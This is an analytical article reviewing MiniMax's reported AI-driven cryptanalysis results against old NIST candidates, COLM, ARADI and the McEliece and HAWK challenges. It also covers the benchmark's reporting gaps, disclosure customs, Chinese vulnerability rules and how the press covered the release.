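- **LAC-128** mishandled doctored messages. The program should have included the incoming ciphertext in the key it derived after a failed decryption, but it never copied the ciphertext into place and used whatever happened to be in that part of memory. This breaks the scheme's protection against an attacker who sends altered messages and watches the results.

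The remaining seven are described in only about a line altogether. KCL truncated the random seed from which it derives its secrets, and LEDAkem had wrong parameter settings. ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1 and ForkAE had problems that included skipped rounds, faulty random sampling and reads or writes outside the intended memory. ISAP is the most notable of the seven because it was one of the ten finalists in the lightweight competition and its code had been public for years.

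These bugs are not flaws in the designs. A program that follows the DRS specification and uses "&&" rejects MIM's forgeries, and the lattice problem behind the scheme is as hard as before. MiniMax makes the same distinction when it introduces its work, writing that cryptanalysis "targets the design itself" whereas software vulnerability research looks for coding errors, so by its definition finding these bugs was software vulnerability research.

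The findings are still useful to anyone who has copied the designers' code, but few products are likely to contain the faulty programs because none of the ten schemes became a NIST standard.

The bugs also affect how to interpret scores on this benchmark. Fluri and colleagues kept the designers' code as submitted because correcting and rechecking so many programs would have been impractical, and because cryptographers would not have reviewed the corrected versions. This was reasonable, but most of the July models' full-strength breaks came from coding errors, so a high full-strength score on Tier 2 could reflect skill at reading C code rather than at cryptanalysis.

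### Newer designs: COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI

The newer designs are potentially more interesting because most of them had not already lost a competition. COLM, an authenticated encryption scheme, was among the 2019 winners of CAESAR, a competition that academic cryptographers organised independently of NIST. It was the judges' second choice in the category for designs that stay reasonably safe when users make mistakes.

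Faisal (2026) reports in *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* that MIM forged authenticated ciphertexts for COLM with two encryption queries, so the attacker needs the key's owner to encrypt only two messages.

COLM's designers had a proof that, as long as the block cipher inside it is sound, forgery stays hard until an attacker has processed roughly 2^64 blocks of data. Earlier published attacks were consistent with that, because they made forgery easy only after the attacker had done about 2^64 work to recover a secret internal value. A forgery with only two queries means that the proof contains a mistake or that the attack does something the proof does not cover. Proofs of this kind have failed before, including one exposed by the KINDI attack in July. If MIM's attack works against COLM exactly as specified, it is probably the most surprising of MIM's results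 on designs, because COLM had a proof and had been through several years of competition.

Faisal reports that MIM recovered the keys of SBC-VOLE, a signature scheme that appeared at ASIACRYPT 2025, one of the main annual cryptography conferences. SBC stands for "subfield bilinear collision", a mathematical problem that cryptographers proposed as a basis for signatures only in 2024.

SBC-VOLE had been peer reviewed but had not gone through anything like a NIST competition. Conference reviewers check that a paper's arguments make sense and that its parameters look plausible. They have weeks, and many other papers to read, so they rarely try to break a scheme. A practical attack within a year of publication is bad for the scheme, but it isn't unusual for a signature based on a new problem.

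The US National Security Agency (NSA) published ARADI, a block cipher for encrypting computer memory, in 2024. Every delay in memory encryption slows down the whole machine, so ARADI's designers wanted it to be very fast. It has 128-bit blocks, 256-bit keys and 16 rounds. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) states that MIM's attacks are on reduced-round versions.

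MIM's practical attack covers eight rounds, half of the cipher, and recovers the complete key in as little as 2.4 seconds on one core. MIM has only theoretical attacks on nine to twelve rounds. No attack reaches the last four rounds, so the full cipher has a security margin of 25%.

高 also writes that earlier researchers had managed at most five rounds. That can be true only of practical attacks, because within months of ARADI's publication cryptographers had outlined a ten-round attack that required far more computation than any computer could perform. MIM therefore extended the theoretical record by at most two rounds and the practical record by three, from five to eight.

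Comparison with other ciphers makes ARADI's position look fairly ordinary. The list of best published attacks that Fluri and colleagues compiled for their challenge set includes the following:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked on paper | Total rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| AES (128-bit key) | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 | 32 | 72% |
| ARADI, after MIM | 12 | 16 | 75% |
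| Present-80 | 29 | 31 | 94% |

Speck and Simon are also NSA designs, and Present is an international standard for small devices. Practical attacks on AES cover five or six of its ten rounds, about the same share as MIM's eight out of 16. ARADI's age does count against it. Cryptographers have studied AES for more than 25 years and ARADI for only two, so attacks on ARADI have had far less time to improve.

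By the usual standard ARADI is not broken, since nobody has an attack on all 16 rounds that is faster than trying every key. A cryptographer who spoke to 高 thought it was too early to say whether the cipher is completely broken, because its designers have never explained how they chose its parameters. That is a fair complaint about a cipher from an intelligence agency.

### The missing count of failures

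MiniMax says it evaluated MIM on Tier 2 and introduces the results with "Examples include". It does not say whether MIM attempted all 142 targets or how many it failed to break. Faisal also noted that the post reports selected successes.

MiniMax must know the results of whatever it ran, because the benchmark's set-up, which the company says it followed, produces a win or a loss for each scheme at full strength and for each weakened version. A single line of scores would have let readers compare MIM with the five models from July.

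Without it, one can only count the schemes that MiniMax names in this part of its announcement. There are 14, four with broken designs and ten with faulty code. Mythos 5 broke 12 schemes at full strength with two hours per task, and 21 with sixteen. But MiniMax does not show that each of the ten bugs leads to an attack that would pass the benchmark's test, and it may have left out other successes, so the true score could be 10 or 60. 高 writes that MiniMax exceeded the July ceiling of 6 to 12 Tier 2 problems, but the published examples are not enough to confirm or refute this.

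The number of genuine design breaks is a more promising comparison. MiniMax reports four among the NIST candidates, while the five July models together found two, in SpoC and KINDI. That probably reflects real progress. However, MIM went beyond the benchmark's rules on at least one of the four by repairing LOCKER's code before attacking its mathematics, and the July models had no chance to do the same. We also don't know how long MIM worked on each target or how many times it tried.

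The gap also prevents readers from learning anything about the schemes that MiniMax doesn't mention. If MIM had spent many hours on a particular SHA-3 entry from 2008 and found nothing, that would be mild evidence that the design is sound, and it might be the best evidence available if hardly anyone else had studied it. But a scheme's absence from the announcement could mean that MIM tried and failed to break it, that MIM never tried, or that MiniMax had better examples to show.

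The same problem applies to the newer designs, where there isn't even a fixed list of targets. If MIM examined five recent signature schemes and recovered keys from one, that would suggest many schemes in conference papers are insecure, but if it examined 300, SBC-VOLE may simply have been the weakest.

Only one of the results comes with a count of the cases MIM tried. 高 reports that MIM tried a general form of its attack on LOCKER and ROLLO against 27 parameter sets and beat the best published result on 14 of them. This is not quite a success rate, because MIM may have solved some of the other 13 without setting a record. But it does show that the method has limits, which are not apparent from the two examples that took seconds.

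These omissions don't weaken the individual attacks. Two different messages with the same Waterfall output prove that Waterfall is not collision resistant, however many other hash functions MIM failed to break.

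## Records on public challenges and what the speed comparisons mean

MIM also recovered secret keys in two public challenges, one built on the McEliece encryption scheme and the other on HAWK. Anyone can check the keys in moments, but the accompanying headline figure, a speed-up of up to 43,400 times, is much harder to interpret.

### The TII McEliece challenge

McEliece dates from 1978 and is the oldest public-key scheme based on error-correcting codes. It limits how many positions contain errors, whereas LOCKER and ROLLO limit the rank of the errors. The secret key describes a Goppa code, whose structure lets the owner remove the errors quickly. The public key is a scrambled version of the same code, which should look random to everyone else. The modern version, Classic McEliece, reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum process. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) mentions that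 it also became part of an international encryption standard in 2026.

Recovering a McEliece secret key generally takes far more computation than decoding a single message, so researchers had mostly neglected the problem. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, gave key recovery its own track in a public contest that ran from May 2023 to May 2024.

Technology Innovation Institute's *The TII McEliece Challenges* gives the contest rules. Each key-recovery instance consists of a public key and a description of the underlying finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). Solvers must submit a polynomial and an ordered list of field elements, which together define the secret Goppa code. The website checks answers automatically and lists the first person or team to solve each instance. The contest offered $75,000 across all its tracks and paid out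 $22,000, according to Technology Innovation Institute's *TII McEliece Encryption Challenges Winners Announced* (2024). The instances are still open for practice.

TII labelled the key-recovery instances from 22 to 255 bits. These labels measure only the most naive attack, which guesses the polynomial and the list outright, so they are not bits of security in the usual sense. TII-252, for example, uses 1,008 of the 1,024 elements in its field. About 116 of its 252 bits come from the number of ways to choose the 16 missing elements, although no serious attack tries these choices one by one.

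The actual sizes are a better guide. TII-252 uses a code of length 1,008 that corrects 11 errors, and its public key is about 12 kilobytes. The smallest version of Classic McEliece submitted to NIST uses a code of length 3,488 that corrects 64 errors, and its public key is 261 kilobytes. Software from 2008 can decode individual messages on a single processor core, even for the TII instance with the highest label. When TII announced the contest, critics objected on NIST's mailing list that people would mistake a solved instance for an attack on McEliece itself.

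### The 94 recovered keys

MIM recovered 94 private keys. TechNode reports that 55 of them belong to instances with no previously published solution, which implies that the other 39 instances already had one.

When the contest closed in 2024, the highest label anyone had solved was 83 bits. Human researchers went well beyond that in 2026. In March Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich (2026), in *An attack on the CFS scheme and on TII McEliece challenges*, recovered keys for instances with labels of up to 210 bits. They also broke their main target, a 25-year-old signature scheme built on similar codes. In June Tobias Hemmert, of the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), solved further instances by a different method. *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert, 2026) describes how to find polynomials that vanish to an unusually high order at the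 points defining the code, and how to use their structure to recover the key.

Two months later Saarinen (2026), in *HOVER*, replaced the slowest part of Hemmert's approach, a search for hidden directions, with linear algebra. A large language model had found the main shortcut, so MIM was not the first AI system to contribute to records on this challenge. Saarinen solved five instances:

| Instance | Code length | Errors corrected | Time | Machine |
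|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII-129 | 509 | 9 | 4 h 30 min | Server with 28 virtual processors |
| TII-213 | 496 | 10 | 6 h 45 min | Server with 28 virtual processors |
| TII-240 | 1,010 | 11 | 3 min 6 s | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 1,009 | 11 | 3 min 11 s | 12-core laptop |
| TII-252 | 1,008 | 11 | 6 min 15 s | 12-core laptop |

A laptop solved TII-252 in about six minutes, while a server needed four and a half hours for TII-129, so a high label doesn't make an instance hard for these methods. MiniMax describes its results as "dozens of previously unsolved high-order instances", but some of those may have been fairly easy by the time MIM attempted them. The total of 94 solved instances is still impressive, because a program has to handle many different combinations of code length and number of errors to solve that many.

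The keys themselves are hard to dispute because a reader can check them by rebuilding the public key from the polynomial and the list, then comparing it with the one TII published. A wrong answer will not match, and the check does not require knowing how MIM found the right one.

The count of 55 is harder to check. TII's leaderboard names only the first solver of each instance, so it can't record all 94 keys. It may not show which instances were unsolved either, because researchers can publish solutions elsewhere. Saarinen, for instance, posted his keys in a public code repository, where anyone who consulted only the leaderboard could have missed them.

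### Where the figure of 43,400 comes from

A recovered key also doesn't show how long the attack took. Readers have to rely on the reported times, which are inconsistent, or run the program themselves.

高 writes that the best earlier record was 9.2 hours for one instance and that MIM's program needed as little as 1.8 seconds on a 64-core server, a speed-up of 43,400 times. But going from 9.2 hours to 1.8 seconds is a speed-up of 18,400 times. Faisal gives a range of 1.8 to 5.36 seconds for the new program, and at 5.36 seconds the speed-up would be about 6,200 times.

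The published times of 9.2 hours for the old program and 1.8 seconds for the new one give a speedup of about 18,400 times, less than half the headline figure of 43,400. The headline figure may come from a different instance, since MiniMax reports it as a maximum, or it may compare total processor time rather than elapsed time.

The two articles also disagree about what MIM's program was faster than. 高 says it was a record from a leading cryptography conference, while Faisal says it was Anthropic's "multi-GPU cluster". MiniMax's phrase "prior state-of-the-art solvers" could refer to either. The conference record seems more likely, because Anthropic's two July papers were about HAWK and AES, while two of the new academic attacks on McEliece-type codes appeared at CRYPTO 2026. Faisal may have carried Anthropic's name over from the HAWK comparison, in which the baseline was Anthropic's.

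The speed comparison also depends on the hardware that ran the earlier program. If it ran on one core, the new server's 64 cores could make the computation up to 64 times faster without any improvement in the method. If it ran on a cluster of graphics processors, the comparison might understate MIM's achievement.

The speedup combines a mathematical gain with a programming gain. MIM found structure in the problem that made the systems of equations up to 6.59 times smaller, and it also tuned the code closely to modern processors. With the standard method for solving linear equations, the work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so if the system had 6.59 times fewer unknowns, the mathematics would account for a speedup of about 290 times. Better code or bigger hardware would then have to supply another factor of about 64 to reach 18,400, or about 150 to reach 43,400.

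This is a rough calculation. The largest reduction may not have occurred in the fastest instance, and the work in many solvers grows more slowly than the cube, in which case the mathematics contributed less. A large gain from programming would not be surprising, since cryptographers usually write attack code to show that an idea works and have little reason to make it fast. 高 likewise says that in the McEliece and HAWK results, people had already found the approach and MIM made it much faster.

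### The HAWK comparison

The arithmetic behind the HAWK speed comparison is correct. Anthropic's July 2026 attack took nearly four hours on a 96-core server, and Faisal reports that MIM's program recovered an equivalent private key in 30 minutes on a single core. The new program therefore used 0.5 core-hours instead of about 384, or roughly 770 times fewer. The ratio is about 710 if the earlier attack's more exact expected time of three hours and 42 minutes is used. In elapsed time, the new program was only seven or eight times faster.

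The ratio of core-hours probably makes MIM look slightly better than it is, because a program that divides its work among 96 cores loses some time to coordination, which a single-core program avoids. The time to recover a key can also vary between keys, so a single 30-minute run would be weaker evidence than an average over many runs.

Anthropic's estimate suggests that there was plenty of room for a faster program. It put the expected work for this small version of HAWK at about 2^38 steps, but 355 core-hours at three billion cycles a second is around 2^52 processor cycles. Estimates of this kind leave out a lot of routine computation, so some gap is expected, but this one is a factor of about 16,000. MIM's half-hour on one core comes to about 2^42 cycles.

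For the same reason, the full-size versions of HAWK are not 770 times weaker than Anthropic thought. The estimates for those versions count the steps in the algorithm. A more efficient program spends less time on each step, but only a further mathematical improvement would reduce the number of steps.

### From small instances to full-size parameters

Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that Anthropic's success against HAWK-256, the small challenge version, demonstrates a real weakness in the scheme even though the instance is weakened. Straznickas and Weis's proof covers every size of HAWK, so this success confirmed something that also held for the larger versions.

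There is no comparable result for the TII keys. The attacks that work well on them depend heavily on the shape of the code, and the work required grows steeply as the code gets longer and corrects more errors. Hemmert expects the June method to apply to Classic McEliece in principle, but to require computation "still significantly higher than the targeted security level". Saarinen analysed the faster variant and also found no threat to the real parameters. TII warned in its rules that the best algorithms for its reduced instances might differ from those for full-size instances.

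The scheme's designers were blunter. In June, Classic McEliece (2026) responded to another of the year's algebraic attacks by noting that it would take far more than 2^256 operations by its inventors' own estimates. That is slower than an absurdly slow attack already described in the scheme's documentation. The designers have an interest in defending their work, but Saarinen, who has no such stake, also put most of the year's new attacks above 2^256 operations at full size.

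MIM's speed-up barely changes this. Even a factor of 43,400 is only about 2^15, so an attack that needed 2^256 operations would still need 2^241. To threaten Classic McEliece, MIM would have to make the number of operations grow more slowly with instance size, and a fast time on one small instance isn't enough to tell whether it does. Times on a series of increasingly large instances would be more useful, particularly if the instances had proportions close to those of the real scheme.

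The security of Classic McEliece was nevertheless already in doubt when MiniMax published. On 2 October 2026, Ivezic (2026) reported in *Classic McEliece* that BSI was advising against new deployments. Researchers had begun to estimate that recovering a full-size key would take less work than the designers claimed, though nobody had a practical attack. BSI's advice came seven weeks before MiniMax's release, so it cannot have been based on MIM's results.

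The doubt about full-size keys came from separate research, not from the work on TII's small ones. Over the summer, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published a new way to tell a McEliece public key from a random code. That alone does not reveal messages or keys, and at full size the method would need an estimated 13 to 380 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes). It was unclear whether someone could turn it into a full attack. In mid-August Saarinen still regarded this as a conjecture, because its inventors had not managed a complete test even on toy examples.

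Another researcher, Vedenev, then proposed using it to recover keys. Within about a week, Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that the proposal treated certain equations as independent when experiments showed they were not.

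## What MiniMax released, what it kept back and whom it told

MiniMax published attack code along with its reports, so anyone can run the programs and check the running times it claims. It did not publish the model, so outsiders can check whether the attacks work much more easily than they can find out how MIM arrived at them.

### From Friday's upload to Sunday's announcement

MiniMax put the reports and code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on Friday 20 November 2026, and its research post carries the same date. The company announced the work through its official public account on the evening of Sunday 22 November, according to *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026), a short item from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经. Chinese technology sites ran the story within the hour, and English-language coverage followed on Monday.

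Some Chinese reports therefore give 22 November as the release date, although the code had been public since Friday the 20th. The two-day difference matters little for security, but it means that any warnings MiniMax gave designers before publication must have gone out before that Friday.

### Eight reports with code

Faisal counts eight analysis reports with runnable proof-of-concept code, and TechNode describes a repository of papers and code for examining the individual results. Neither lists the reports by title. There are eight main results if LOCKER and ROLLO-I count as one, which would be natural because MIM used a general form of the same attack on both. But MiniMax may have divided the results differently, and the reference-code bugs must also fit in somewhere. The table lists what the code for each result must produce if the attack works.

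| Result | What a successful run has to produce |
|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Two different messages with the same output |
| Blender-256 | The same, using a copy of the official program without its 64-bit bugs |
| LOCKER and ROLLO-I | The shared secret (LOCKER) or a working secret key (ROLLO-I), starting from public information |
| COLM | A message that passes the authenticity check although the key's owner never produced it |
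| SBC-VOLE | A key that signs new messages |
| ARADI | The complete key of the eight-round version |
| TII McEliece challenge | Secret keys that regenerate the public keys TII posted |
| HAWK challenge | A key equivalent to the secret one, within about half an hour on one core |

MiniMax argues that this kind of test leaves no room for a model to make things up: "The script either recovers the target secret or it does not". Running a script does show whether an attack works, but not whether the accompanying report explains it correctly, and nobody can run the theoretical attacks on ARADI.

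A cryptographer who had worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics gave 高 a longer list of requirements for a valid result. The researchers have to state what the attacker can see and how many queries are allowed. They have to turn the idea into a derivation and then into a program that produces a key, a forgery or a collision. They also have to report how much time, memory, data and computing power the attack needs. The attack has to work repeatedly on ordinary equipment, and somebody else has to verify it.

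MiniMax's announcement meets much of this list for the attacks it describes in detail. It gives a time and a machine for most of them, a memory figure for LOCKER and a query count for DRS. MiniMax could not supply the outside check itself, but it made one possible by releasing the code.

Working code also improves estimates of how much computation larger attacks would need. The software described in *cryptattacktester* (2024) pairs attack programs with formulas that predict the computation they require, and checks the two against each other. It includes overheads that earlier analyses on paper left out. The paper identifies gaps in those analyses that total roughly 10 bits, depending on the parameters, or a factor of about a thousand. An error of that size would not make Waterfall secure, but it could matter a great deal for a scheme with a narrow security margin.

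### What MiniMax kept back

MiniMax has not released MIM's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and offers no API through which others could use the model. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that qualified researchers can ask for access by email, but it gives no criteria for who qualifies and does not mention anyone who has been given access.

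MiniMax let anyone download M3 but has kept MIM private. According to *MiniMax M4* (Dobler, 2026), it has since also weakened the attack abilities of its next public model, M4, and delayed the release of its weights. Keeping MIM private makes sense for security, because each published program attacks only one design or a small family of designs, while someone with access to MIM could direct it at whatever they chose. But as CoinLab observes, this leaves outsiders with public code from a model they cannot test.

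It is harder to tell how much of MIM's reasoning the company has released. In 网易智能's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026), a story from NetEase's technology channel, MiniMax says it has published the experiments' reasoning traces as technical reports and code, and invites researchers to test them. A technical report normally presents the argument that worked, while a trace would also include the failed attempts, the papers the model opened and anything staff typed along the way.

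Those details would settle questions that the code leaves open. A transcript of the Waterfall run, for example, would show whether MIM had read about the old theoretical attack before it found its own. MiniMax cites MIM's "independent reasoning traces" as evidence that the model can analyse the mathematics directly, so readers have good reason to want the original traces. AI companies seldom publish these, partly because competitors can use them to train their own models. Anthropic's published account of its AES discovery was also rewritten.

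The early coverage gives no figure for what the research cost. Anthropic said each of its two July results cost about $100,000, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* adds that the AES run used roughly a billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A comparable number for MIM would be more useful than another speed record. If a break like the one on Waterfall costs a few hundred dollars to find, a university group could have a model examine every abandoned NIST candidate, whereas at $100,000 only a handful of companies and governments could.

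### Who did the work

According to TechNode, MiniMax says the findings "primarily originated from its internal model" and that its research team organized and verified them. Anthropic's researchers wrote something similar about HAWK. In its own post, MiniMax describes the work as automated cryptanalysis that its research team carried out with the model.

"Primarily" leaves room for human ideas, and "organized" could mean anything from correcting the formatting to choosing the targets. The benchmark supplied the list of NIST candidates, but somebody had to decide that MIM should also look at COLM, ARADI and a signature scheme from ASIACRYPT 2025. That choice may have contributed a good deal to the success. Readers could judge how much people contributed to Anthropic's AES project in July because the company quoted its researcher's messages.

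It is also unclear how much work it took to verify the attacks. Staff could have checked most of MIM's attacks quickly by running them, but they would have had to read the theoretical attacks on ARADI slowly, as was the case with Anthropic's AES attack.

### AES, RSA and SHA-256

MiniMax added a reassurance to its announcement. As IT之家's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* (2026) relays it, the findings do not affect the security of mainstream standards such as AES, RSA and SHA-256. (RSA is the public-key scheme that much of the internet has used for decades, and SHA-256 is the most common hash function.)

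The statement is credible, since none of the published attacks targets these three or any closely similar design. However, it covers only what MiniMax published, and people could easily mistake it for a finding about what MIM can do. Reduced versions of AES are among the Tier 2 targets, but MiniMax reports no result on them. RSA and SHA-256 were not entered in any of the four NIST competitions, so the benchmark did not test MIM on either.

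### Notice to the designers

According to Faisal, MiniMax says it notified the designers of the affected schemes before publishing. He gives no dates and quotes none of the designers, so it is unclear how much notice they had. By comparison, HAWK's designers had Anthropic's attack for at least four weeks before it became public.

For several of the targets, the length of the notice hardly matters. Waterfall and Blender each had a single designer, who entered a competition in 2008 and lost. TII posted its puzzles so that people would solve them, and HAWK's designers had already withdrawn their scheme. ARADI is more unusual because its designers work for the NSA. If MiniMax's statement is literally true, a Chinese company wrote to an American intelligence agency about weaknesses in one of the agency's ciphers.

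A warning would have been more useful to the designers of COLM and SBC-VOLE. With a few weeks' notice, COLM's designers could have checked whether the forgery works against their specification or only against a particular program, looked for the mistake in their proof, and published their findings alongside the attack. Without those findings, outsiders have to work out for themselves how to reconcile the attack with the proof.

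Advance notice usually helps most with bugs, because somebody can fix them. Faisal mentions no corrections to the reference code, and it isn't obvious who would issue them. NIST keeps each submission as a record of what the team entered, and most designers who lost a competition years ago have moved on to other work. Programmers may also have copied the files into projects the designers don't know about.

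The simplest fix is for DRS, where anyone who still has the program can follow MiniMax's announcement and change the "&" in the signature check to "&&". The description of the LAC-128 bug is nearly as helpful, since it identifies the step that the program leaves out. The announcement is much less help to a programmer who maintains a copy of REMUS-N1 or ForkAE, because it covers those schemes and several others in a single sentence.

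### Two customs of disclosure

Academic cryptographers normally publish attacks in full, and they don't need the designer's permission. NIST's competitions depend on this, because the agency cannot compare candidates if researchers keep the weaknesses they find secret. Major conferences archive the code that accompanies papers, including attack code. Researchers have even released code that attacks weakened versions of Kyber, a key-exchange scheme that NIST has standardized. When Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in 2022, they published a working program with their paper, although NIST was still considering the scheme.

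People who find flaws in software usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and the public later. They also set a deadline, because some makers would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has traditionally allowed 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, which mediates between finders and makers, has allowed 45.

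Disclosure customs differ for products and competition candidates because a product's users remain exposed until they install an update. A competition candidate usually has no users, and often no update could fix it because the flaw is in the mathematics.

Cryptographers do follow the slower custom when their attacks affect real products. In 2008 a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke the MIFARE Classic, a chip in millions of travel cards and building passes. They told its manufacturer, NXP, about half a year before their paper appeared. NXP sued to stop publication and lost. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first SHA-1 collision. They published two colliding files immediately but said they would hold back the program for 90 days.

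MiniMax's attacks on the designs fit the academic custom, under which telling the authors in advance is a courtesy. The bugs in the reference code are software flaws, and the custom for those would also call for a date of notice, a reasonable wait before publication and a corrected program if someone is still available to write one.

### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

MiniMax also has to consider Chinese law. In July 2021 three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products, which took effect that September. The rules cover companies that supply "network products" (hardware and software) and anyone in China who finds or publishes vulnerabilities in them.

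A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to MIIT within two days. The people who found the flaw have no such deadline, but the rules restrict what they may do with it:

- They may not publish the flaw before the supplier has a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the supplier and reported to the authorities.
- They may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals, other than the product's supplier.
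- They may not release programs made specifically for exploiting flaws to endanger network security.

A flaw in an abstract design probably falls outside these rules. Waterfall is a description of a calculation, and nobody supplies it as a product or could patch it. Chinese technical standards count design mistakes as vulnerabilities, but only in the design of a product or service. If a company sold a memory chip that used ARADI, a practical attack on the full cipher would presumably count as a vulnerability in the chip.

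Reference code is harder to judge because it is software. Log4j, a free component used in many programs, suggests that the authorities do not care whether anyone sells the software. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j and reported it to the component's volunteer maintainers abroad. MIIT then suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

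Still, Log4j was running on servers worldwide, while the DRS program exists to show judges how DRS works. The most natural reading is that an unused demonstration program is not a network product. If an official disagreed, MiniMax would have needed corrected code or a report to the authorities before publishing the bugs. It could still have written to foreign designers if they counted as the suppliers. It could not have sent early copies to a foreign agency such as NIST, whereas Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its July results.

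### Whether to publish attack code

The best reason to publish the programs is that anyone can then confirm the results. Without them, MiniMax could still have supplied some evidence, such as colliding messages and the recovered TII keys. A sceptic could also have generated a fresh ROLLO-I key pair and challenged MiniMax to recover the secret key from the public one. But nobody else could have measured the running times, and MiniMax could have chosen which challenges to answer. With the program, a student can repeat the test on a hundred fresh keys without MiniMax's help.

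MiniMax can also point out that none of its targets is known to protect a live system, but nobody keeps a register of who uses which cipher. Bouncy Castle, a popular cryptographic library, has included its own version of ISAP. LAC won a first prize in a Chinese competition for new algorithms after NIST had accepted it as a candidate, which may have given some developer a reason to try it. COLM is the broken design most likely to have found users, because it won a competition and programmers look for that when choosing a scheme.

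Old cryptography can stay in use for years after it is broken. In 2012 investigators discovered that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, eight years after cryptographers first published collisions for MD5. The case is a weak argument for secrecy, because Flame's makers had developed their own variant of the attack and withholding the academic programs would not have stopped them. The danger came from a system whose owner had not acted on public warnings. Someone who unknowingly depends on COLM is more likely to hear about the problem if the attack is public, but the published program also lets an attacker carry out the attack without understanding it.

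The other worry is that the techniques may carry over to designs that people still care about. MIM's general attack on LOCKER and ROLLO set records on about half the parameter sets tested, so it clearly works in more than one case. Other schemes depend on related decoding problems, including RYDE, which was among NIST's second-round signature candidates in 2024. But the written report contains this kind of technique as much as the program does, so a capable attacker could rebuild the program from the report, and AI models have made that quicker. Withholding both would also keep the method from RYDE's designers, who have the strongest reason to test it against their own scheme.

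The benchmark paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduced in July, calls the stakes of cryptanalysis "unusually high" because of what cryptography protects. The stakes are close to zero for the old hash functions, so a delay would have achieved nothing. MiniMax could have published the reports on COLM, SBC-VOLE and the code bugs in November and the programs 90 days later, as the SHA-1 researchers planned to do. Outsiders would have taken longer to confirm the results, but any remaining users would have had three months to switch.

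## How the press and cryptographers responded

Several Chinese technology and business outlets and a few small sites elsewhere covered MiniMax's release. No large international news organisation appears to have covered it in November. The South China Morning Post wrote about the company in December, but that report was mainly about MiniMax's next public model, judging by the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026).

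Two named researchers, a mathematician at Anthropic and a quantum cryptographer, took notice of the attacks. Neither is known for breaking ciphers, and the articles that mention them report no opinion from either on how good the attacks are.

### Coverage in China and abroad

Four Chinese outlets published short items within half an hour of each other on the evening of Sunday 22 November. They had little time to do more than shorten the company's announcement. TMTPost's *MiniMax公布最新内部模型的自动化密码分析研究进展* (2026) and the item from 第一财经 use nearly the same sentences to describe previously unknown flaws and theoretical attacks that now take seconds or minutes. Both cover only the old NIST candidates, the first of MiniMax's three groups of results, and leave out the company's reassurance about everyday standards.

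IT之家 (IT Home) kept the reassurance but put MiniMax's new records in international challenges in its headline. 网易智能, the NetEase channel, also kept it and presented the work as MiniMax's attempt to move into "AI for science".

高 took up that theme four days later, with much more enthusiasm, in a long Leiphone article. He or she opens by pairing MiniMax's release with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic had released the same day with the help of Claude. 高 writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been announcing big scientific results for half a year, and that with MiniMax a Chinese model had now taken on equally difficult research. One heading describes the period as running from Anthropic's breakthrough to MiniMax's clean sweep. The article is still the most informative of the November reports, because 高 explains how several of the attacks work and gives figures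 that the shorter reports leave out.

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, ran three sober paragraphs on 23 November. MiniMax had said that its findings do not affect the security of the everyday standards AES, RSA and SHA-256. TechNode wrote that the published work "does not establish attacks" on them, which was better wording because the evidence supports only that narrower claim.

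The German online magazine Dr. Web was even more guarded. The headline of Seyfferth (2026), *MiniMax-KI soll Verschlüsselungen aus der Forschung geknackt haben*, uses the verb "soll", which in German indicates that the writer is reporting a claim without vouching for it. According to its summary, the article covers what is true, what is missing, and what companies in German-speaking countries should do.

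Faisal's article for Paktechstan, a small Pakistani technology site, had a much more excited headline about puzzles "no one had solved". But he noted that MiniMax had reported only selected successes and that nobody had yet established that outsiders could reproduce the results.

### What changed in the retelling

Faisal's article also misstates MiniMax's claim about earlier attacks by leaving out the word "practical". MiniMax wrote that its model had produced the first practical breaks of candidates with "no known practical attacks", which is defensible. Faisal's introduction calls them designs "that had no known attacks", which is false because cryptographers had published theoretical attacks on Waterfall, Blender and ROLLO years earlier. He also calls Blender a candidate that "had stood unbroken", although MiniMax mentions that earlier models had beaten it through bugs in its code.

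高's Leiphone headline said the model needed only milliseconds to solve a cryptographic mystery that had gathered dust for 18 years, a claim that does not appear in MiniMax's entry on Waterfall. Waterfall did enter the SHA-3 competition 18 years earlier, in 2008, but the headline suggests 18 years of failed attempts. Waterfall's submitter conceded defeat during the first round, and after that hardly anyone had a reason to spend time producing an actual collision. The article mentions the old theoretical attack further down, but it also says all the Tier 2 candidates survived years of strict examination by the world's leading researchers, which is not true of Waterfall.

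The dates alone disprove 高's claim that cryptographers had been inspecting the faulty reference code in public for more than ten years. The ten schemes that MiniMax names all come from the post-quantum and lightweight competitions, and NIST first asked for entries to those in 2016 and 2018.

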